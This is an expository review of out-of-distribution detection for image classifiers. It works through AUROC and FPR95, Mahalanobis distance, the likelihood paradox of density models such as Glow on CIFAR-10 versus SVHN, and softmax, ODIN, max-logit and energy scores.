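# Statistical detection of out-of-distribution images and its reliability across datasets

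## What these detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the training data, or shows a different kind of thing. For an image classifier, a detector computes a score for each picture and uses it to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer. Pictures that match the training data are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. The usual motivation is practical, because classifiers in use receive pictures they should reject. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier, which will eventually receive a selfie and should reject it instead of labelling it as a food. Research under this name is about a decade old and has produced many detectors, but their results often don't carry over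 from one collection of images to another. *OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), compared about 40 methods on a common set of benchmarks and found that none was best on all of them.

A classifier needs a detector because it assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified every dog as an airplane, a cat or a truck. A detector based on the network's internal features did hardly better than chance at separating the dogs from the known classes, because nothing in the training had required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples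 in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

### From picture to probabilities

A classifier reaches its answer in stages. A long series of layers turns the pixels into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarises the picture. The final layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The result is the class's logit, a raw number with no fixed scale. Last comes the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

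pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a logit of 4 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for truck and 1.7% for airplane. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 raises its probability to 97.6%. The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that modest differences between logits become near-certainty, which is one reason Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading these probabilities as confidence. The probabilities also add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so they only measure how likely each known class is relative to the others. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

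A detector can read from any point on this path. The simplest takes the highest softmax probability as its score. Others use the logits, the feature vector, or a combination. The network that supplies the feature vectors is called the backbone. Most commonly used detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished classifier without retraining it, which makes them attractive to anyone using a large network that someone else trained.

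A detector that uses an earlier stage of the classifier's computation has more information, but it cannot recover information missing from that stage. Logits are a function of the features, as Li and colleagues point out, so if a dog image and a cat image have the same features, they also have the same logits and probabilities.

### Means, covariances and principal directions

Detectors that use the feature vector need a description of where ID images normally lie in feature space. This description is computed from a reference set of ID images, usually the training images. Two standard summaries are the mean and the covariance matrix, which a sketch with only two features can illustrate.

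The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies (its variance) and how far the two rise and fall together (their covariance). If both features average 10 over the reference set, each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, the matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). On a plot, the images form a cigar-shaped cloud around the point (10, 10), tilted at 45 degrees because an image that is high on one feature tends to be high on the other. The axes of the cigar are the principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The variances along these axes are its eigenvalues. They are 9 along the cigar and 1 across it, so the standard deviations are 3 and 1.

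Two new images have features (13, 13) and (13, 7). Both lie 4.24 from the mean in ordinary distance. Each feature is only 1.3 standard deviations from its average, so checking one feature at a time would not reveal anything unusual about either image. Measured in standard deviations along the axes of the cloud, however, (13, 13) is 1.4 from the mean and (13, 7) is 4.2. If the cloud follows a normal distribution, more than a third of ID images lie at least as far out as (13, 13), and about one in 8,000 lies at least as far out as (13, 7). This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix.

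Another test also uses the principal directions. It rebuilds each feature vector from the long direction alone and measures what is left over. The point (13, 13) leaves no remainder, while (13, 7) leaves 4.24. But (25, 25) also leaves no remainder, although it lies seven standard deviations from the mean. The two tests detect different kinds of departure, so an image can pass one and fail the other badly.

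Statisticians developed these methods long before deep learning. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) traces principal component analysis, the method of finding these directions, to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. P. C. Mahalanobis published his distance in 1936. In 1947 Hotelling applied such methods to bombsight data, which founded the multivariate branch of industrial quality control. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) reviews this field. An engineer collects measurements while a process runs properly, computes their mean and covariance, and raises an alarm whenever a new item's distance exceeds a limit. A parallel chart tracks the part of each measurement that the main principal components don't capture.

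In the factory version, if the measurements follow a normal distribution with known mean and covariance, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and the engineer can look up the limit that gives any desired rate of false alarms. The features of a neural network are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, so researchers usually set the threshold by experiment, at the score that accepts 95% of ID images.

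### Which differences should count

An image can come from a different distribution in two ways. Under semantic shift, it shows a class that was absent from training, like the dogs above. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the image looks different, perhaps because it is blurred or a cartoon. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a night scene shown to a model trained on daytime pictures. If x is the image and y its label, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x).

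Researchers disagree about which of these a detector should flag, though most work targets only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues defend a strict form of this view. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that a system that rejects the image discards a classification that may well be correct. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for detection, likewise defines every covariate-shifted image as ID. In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues accept this rule for ordinary classification but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should be cautious and classify only images that closely match its training data.

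Some researchers ignore an image's source and count it as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD if it does not. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call this failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*. The same blurred photo of a dog can then be ID for one classifier and OOD for another.

These are disagreements about purpose, and more data will probably not settle them, but they do affect detectors' scores. A detector that rejects every blurred image of a dog earns full credit under the cautious medical rule and a penalty under the rule of Zhang and colleagues.

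The border between the two shifts is not always clear. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class according to the labels, but it could equally be an unusual-looking example of the animal class the network has learned.

### Near and far, and the datasets that recur

Benchmarks for semantic shift usually divide their OOD images into near-OOD, which resemble the training images, and far-OOD, which do not, but their criteria vary. For small-image benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sort datasets by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse for that, so for ImageNet they sort datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder almost by definition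 on ImageNet, whereas on the small-image benchmarks their difficulty is an empirical finding. *COOkeD* reserves "near" for datasets that differ from the training data in class but not in visual style. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, add an "extreme" group, which includes handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier, and a "synthetic" group of artificial test images.

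The same nine datasets appear again and again in this literature. The roles in the table follow the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmarks.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 tiny colour images in 10 classes, such as airplane, bird and truck | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images from the same original collection, in 100 classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
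| SVHN | Digits cropped from photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| ImageNet-1k | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID |
| Textures | Photographs of surface patterns | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet-1k |
| iNaturalist | Nature photographs; the benchmark subset shows plants | Far-OOD for ImageNet-1k |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs selected by hand from the Open Images collection | Far-OOD for ImageNet-1k |
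| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger parent of ImageNet-1k | Near-OOD for ImageNet-1k |
| NINCO | 5,879 images chosen and checked by hand | Near-OOD for ImageNet-1k |

### AUROC and FPR95

The two most commonly reported metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID image gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD image, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is the share of OOD images that pass as ID when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

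Both are easy to compute by hand. The invented scores below are for six ID and four OOD images, and a higher score means the image is more ID-like.

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Six ID images and four OOD images make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Four ID images score above the OOD image at 6, five score above the one at 4, and all six score above the ones at 2 and 1. That gives 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, and an AUROC of 21/24, or 87.5%.

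For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only six ID images, it must accept all six, so it is set at 3. Two of the four OOD images, with scores of 6 and 4, also pass, so the FPR95 is 50%.

A detector can therefore have a fairly high AUROC and still miss half of the outliers at its threshold. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images because they set the threshold. If the ID image at 3 had scored 4.5, FPR95 would fall from 50% to 25%, while AUROC would rise only from 87.5% to 91.7%.

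AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. In the noise experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the digit classifier gave noise an average probability of 91%, but these probabilities still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90% because the digits usually scored even higher. By contrast, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for the dogs shown to the airplane, cat and truck network, so the order was close to random.

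FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive", so readers need to check this when comparing papers. The definition above treats ID images as positive, as do *ImageNet-OOD* and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Other papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5* and *Thinkback* (2021), treat OOD images as positive, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from outside vision, does the same with anomalies in reinforcement learning. Under their definition, the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected. In the ten-image example, catching all four OOD images means rejecting everything up to a score of 6, including the ID images at 3 and 5. FPR95 is then two of six, or 33%, instead of 50%. AUROC stays at 87.5% because swapping the labels and reversing the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

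From here on, ID is the positive class, and FPR95 means the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. This convention is also practical, because an operator can set that threshold using only ID images. Setting a threshold to catch 95% of OOD images would require a sample of outliers that nobody has seen yet.

### When outliers are rare

Neither number depends on how common OOD images are, although the usefulness of an alarm does. Krumpl and colleagues model the images that a deployed classifier receives as a mixture in which an unknown share π is OOD.

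*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO, the best result on that dataset at the time. The detector uses a refined form of the Mahalanobis distance with ConvNextV2-L, a large ImageNet classifier. Suppose that it screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, and that these outliers are about as hard to spot as NINCO's.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
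| ID images | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD images | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 9,423 | 577 | 10,000 |

The threshold rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID images by design, which produces 495 false alarms. It also flags 81.6% of the outliers, or about 82, so about one in seven of the 577 alarms is correct.

At this threshold, a better detector would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. One that caught all 100 outliers would also raise 495 false alarms, so one alarm in six would be correct. The share of outliers among the images matters far more. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were outliers, the original detector would catch 816 of them and raise 450 false alarms, and nearly two alarms in three would be correct.

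Benchmarks tend to have a share of outliers at the high end of this range or above it. In one comparison by Hendrycks and Gimpel, with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, about two thirds of the test images were outliers. They caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. However, precision must be reported with the share of outliers, so the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports it separately for each share it tests.

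An operator who finds 495 false alarms too many can loosen the threshold to accept 99% of ID images, which cuts false alarms to 99. The detector would then also miss some of the 82 OOD images it had caught. The FPR95 of 18.4% doesn't show how many, because it applies to only one threshold.

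## Density models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers

The textbook way to spot unfamiliar images is to fit a probability density to the training images and reject any new image to which that density assigns a low value. This needs no classifier. Christopher Bishop proposed the rule for neural networks in 1994, and it worked in his test, where a density model of four classes picked out data from a fifth. But his inputs were feature vectors of only 16 numbers (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2020). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. By 2018 neural networks could fit densities to data of that size, so researchers could try the rule directly on pixels.

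### The Glow experiment

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The SVHN images are out-of-distribution because they come from a different source and belong to different classes.

Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z through a chain of reversible steps. Most of the work happens in coupling layers, which copy half of the numbers unchanged and use them to compute how far to shift and rescale the other half. Training pushes z towards a standard normal distribution, and the density of an image is then

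log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image. Researchers call log p(x) the log-likelihood and often report it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

Glow averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.389 on SVHN. The gap of 1.075 bits between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at an average house number is roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density at an average CIFAR-10 test image. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images don't explain the gap. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate replication in which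 Glow had an AUROC of 6.9% on this pair, far worse than guessing.

The reversal occurs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, as the textbook rule predicts. They found the same asymmetry between Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. A model trained on clothing assigned higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood), but a model trained on digits did not assign higher likelihoods to clothing. Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers when it was trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

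Two other density models also failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging five separately trained Glows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. The reversal does not require a difference in the volume term, because it also appeared in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. The term had looked responsible because it was much higher for SVHN in the original model, while log p(z) was slightly lower.

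For that constant-volume version, the paper derives an approximate formula for the likelihood gap. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Summed over all positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted gap is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where the α values depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the normal distribution for z. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights. It also implies that pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and the experiment confirmed this. A completely flat grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than any real photograph needed on average.

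### High density in 100 dimensions

Even a perfect density model can assign outliers a higher density than ordinary data. For example, if the ID data follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the log density at a point x is −½‖x‖² + c, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin and c is a constant. Each coordinate of an ID point has variance 1, so the average squared distance is 100 and the average log density is −50 + c. OOD points with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 per coordinate have an average squared distance of 25, so their average log density is higher, at −12.5 + c.

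The log density of ID points has a standard deviation of about 7, so the OOD average is more than five standard deviations above the ID average. Almost every outlier has a higher log density than almost every ID point, so the textbook rule, which flags low-density points as outliers, has an AUROC of nearly zero.

Density is probability per unit of volume, and in 100 dimensions very little volume lies near the centre. Moving inwards from distance 10 to distance 5 multiplies the density by about 10¹⁶ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of about 10³⁰. Samples therefore almost never land at distance 5. They concentrate in a shell around distance 10, which is the typical set of this distribution. The origin is a very untypical point even though it has the highest density.

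### Testing for typicality

If ID images have a characteristic log-likelihood, a detector can reject images whose value is too high as well as those whose value is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for batches of M images that share a source. It computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

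where H is the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of held-out ID images and took the deviation that 99% of those batches stayed within. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test caught. NotMNIST is a set of images of letters.

| Model and training set | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
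| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On the original pair, the test works well with batches of ten images but misses more than half of the batches of two. The last three rows use the same images, yet the test goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding depending on the density model. PixelCNN gave letters the same likelihoods as clothing, so the test had no difference to detect. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had a similar problem with CIFAR-100, where the test caught only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. When CelebA was the training set, CIFAR images matched the average likelihood of the training faces more closely than held-out faces did.

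Requiring batches is also restrictive, because a classifier usually receives images one at a time from unknown sources. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test reached an AUROC of 84.5% on SVHN but 45.8% on CelebA.

A test based on likelihood alone can also miss an odd image. In the 100-dimensional example, the point (10, 0, 0, ..., 0) lies at distance 10 and has a log density of exactly −50 + c, so it passes the test even though its first coordinate is ten standard deviations from the mean. Checking the largest coordinate as well would detect it.

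Morningstar and colleagues build on this idea with density-of-states estimation, a detector that combines several statistics. They train a density model, compute statistics for each training image, such as the log-likelihood and its separate terms, and fit a smoothed histogram to the values of each statistic. A new image's score is the sum of the log heights of these histograms at the image's values. The method works on single images. They report that it beat other unsupervised detectors on the established hard pairs, and that combining statistics worked better than using any one alone.

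Choosing the statistics still requires judgement, however. Li and colleagues note that the origin looks very untypical by its distance but typical by the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for ordinary samples too. The ID data do not determine which of these statistics will be untypical for an unknown outlier.

### Subtracting a second likelihood

Another group of fixes keeps the likelihood but subtracts the part that has little to do with an image's content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, encountered the problem in bacterial DNA, where a model's likelihood depended heavily on the share of Gs and Cs in a sequence. In Fashion-MNIST and MNIST images, the likelihood was similarly tied to the share of black background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

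They treat an input as a background part plus a meaningful part. The main model p learns both. A second model p₀, with the same architecture, trains on copies of the images in which random values replace some of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is then

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models describe the background equally well and the two parts are independent, the background cancels out of the ratio. A low ratio marks an outlier. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to about 93% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On new bacterial classes it rose only from 62.6% to 75.5%. The method needs a suitable damage rate, which the researchers chose using other outliers, NotMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST test and greyscale CIFAR-10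 for the CIFAR-10 test. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same kind of subtraction to a classifier's feature vectors.

Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary file compressor after finding that visually simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its likelihood was −0.9 or stronger across their datasets. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose as it became simpler. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 8.3%.

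Their score is S(x) = b(x) − L(x), where b is the number of bits per dimension under the density model and L is the number the compressor uses. A high S marks an outlier. Since a compressor acts as a density model for images in general, S is also a likelihood ratio. A flat grey image needs few bits under both, so its simplicity alone does not make it look like an inlier. A CIFAR-10 image should need fewer bits under the density model than under the compressor, because the model was trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

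| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, two-sided test | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 84.5% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 68.9% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 45.8% | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 57.6% | 73.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% | 58.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

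The correction removes the reversal on simple images and helps with faces and traffic signs. It does little for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100, and it lowers that model's AUROC from 64.2% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some classes in both datasets overlap with CIFAR-10's, according to the paper, so a perfect score is not expected. Even Glow's 73.6% on CIFAR-100 probably overstates how well the method separates the two datasets, because the comparison uses CIFAR-10's training images as the in-distribution group, and CIFAR-10's own test images score 61.8% against them.

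The score has no parameters to tune, but its performance depends on the compressor. When Fashion-MNIST was ID and MNIST was OOD, Glow reached 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

The results of another proposed fix have been hard to reproduce. In 2018, Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed training several models and subtracting the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean. They reported an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 76.6% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Ren and colleagues got 22.1% on the second pair, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the published performance either.

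### Competing explanations

These results leave little doubt that pixel-level statistics such as variance, background and compressibility largely determine the likelihoods. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether a better model would behave differently.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to the flow architecture. They show that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that suit almost any image. Changing the coupling layers to rely more on image content improved detection. This is good evidence that architecture matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and also assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

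A more general account starts from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution. In the 100-dimensional example, the model fits P perfectly, KL(Q‖p) is 31.8 and Q has 69.3 less entropy than P, which gives the same gap as before, 31.8 − 69.3 = −37.5. The lower entropy of simple outliers raises their average log-likelihood, so the textbook rule works on average only if the model fits them badly enough to offset this.

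The identity doesn't show whether the reversal comes from errors in the model. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that it does, and that the errors are in the learned density. If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, its density on house numbers is zero, so KL(Q‖p) is infinite for a perfect model and no reversal can occur. Errors in the learned density are easy to make because training rewards density only at the training images. House numbers fill so little of the space of possible images that a model can give them enormous density while almost never generating one. Nalisnick and colleagues never saw their CIFAR-10 model generate anything like the house numbers in SVHN.

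Defenders of the typicality account can reply that the Gaussian example has no estimation error. The disagreement is therefore about whether the outliers of interest lie inside the range of the true ID distribution, as they do in the Gaussian example, or outside it. Most people find it more plausible that house numbers lie outside it, but 50,000 training images are too few to establish what a distribution over 3,072 pixel values excludes.

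Work on intrinsic dimension describes how a model can give an image high density while giving little probability to the region around it. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can vary and still look plausible to the model. Suppose a model spreads most of its probability over a cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in all 100 directions, and puts a thousandth of it in a second cloud with a standard deviation of 0.01 in 90 directions and 1 in the other 10. The second cloud has about 10¹⁷⁷ times the density of the first. In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues proposed using this dimension alongside the likelihood, so that an image with high density but few directions of variation can still count as an outlier. This explanation doesn't rule out misestimation, since the thin cloud may itself be an error.

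Li and colleagues go further and argue that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector, as part of their wider case that detectors answer the wrong question. In their simplest example, ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes it describe the data very badly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the score then falls steadily as values increase, and OOD values tend to be higher. They saw a related pattern in flows trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood on faces improved.

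### Diffusion models and recent tests

Newer generative models still have this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training loss gives an approximate likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects this likelihood. It proposed another complexity-corrected ratio, with results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, which detected iNaturalist's plants fairly well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often restore noisy texture images accurately without having trained on any, similar to how the flows studied by Kirichenko and colleagues learned general-purpose transformations.

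*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the original result with Glow. Models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to in-distribution images. The paper describes the effect as strongest when the training images are more complex than the outliers.

Kim and Yoon used the entropy identity to design a fix in their 2026 paper, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. Adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images raises their entropy, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to bring Glow's AUROC close to 100%. A real detector cannot add noise only to the outliers, so their method compares each image with stored ID images in the feature space of a separately trained network and adds more noise to less similar images. The flow then scores the noisy image. This restored the expected order on ten dataset pairs.

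The detector worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, all the detector's information about the image comes from the feature comparison, and the flow only converts the noise level into a score. The detector's success is therefore better evidence for comparing features than for estimating the density of pixels.

In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described the reversal as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores. The paper criticises earlier fixes for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers, and proposes a method that compares likelihoods at many points inside the model. Like the 2019 typicality test, the method tests batches of inputs rather than single images.

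## Classifier confidence and feature distance on sixteen dataset pairs

A detector built on a trained classifier does not model pixels. It can use the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that confidence is lower for unfamiliar images, or it can measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images. Researchers who proposed one kind of detector often reported that it beat the other on datasets they had selected. In 2021 a Stanford group tested both kinds on the same sixteen pairs of datasets and found that which one did better depended on the pair and on how much training data the classifier had.

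### Four scores from the same logits

The simplest output score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

The method uses only values the classifier already computes. In tests, its AUROC was 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 85% for distinguishing handwritten digits from the letters of NotMNIST.

ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to this score. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

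S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. At T = 1000, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 33.41%, barely above one third. What matters for detection is the order of the scores, and temperature can change it. Logits of 5, 3 and −5 give a lower score than 4, 1 and 0 at T = 1 (88.1% against 93.6%) but a higher one at T = 1000 (33.47% against 33.41%). For K classes and a very large T, the score is approximately

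1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (KT)

where z̄ is the average logit. The detector then ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas the ordinary softmax responds mostly to the closest competitors.

ODIN also alters the image before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the score. ODIN moves every value by a small amount ε in that direction, then scores the altered image. This raises log S by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so the scores most sensitive to small pixel changes rise most. ID images tended to gain more than OOD images. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%, with T and ε tuned on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset.

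The other two scores skip the softmax. The maximum logit is simply maxₖ zₖ. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar images should have low energy, so the detector uses −E, which is higher for more ID-like images. (The general formula includes a temperature, here set to 1.)

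The image above, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, has a maximum softmax probability of 93.6% and a maximum logit of 4. The exponentials of its logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so −E is log 58.3, or 4.07. The table compares this image with two other invented ones.

| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4 | 4.07 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 93.6% | 2 | 2.07 |
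| 3.4, 3.4, 0 | 49.2% | 3.4 | 4.11 |

The images in the top two rows have the same softmax confidence but different energies. Every logit is 2 lower for one image than for the other, and subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but −E values of 11.19 and 7.11.

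In the bottom row, two classes fit the image equally well. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this is common on large datasets. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a classifier may divide its probability among several of them for an ordinary training-type image. The softmax score then makes the image look out-of-distribution, while the maximum logit and −E stay high. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC by only 0.14 points. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the same change raised it from 76.0% to 85.8%, but three of the five OOD sets in that average were artificial noise or blobs. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the gain was three points.

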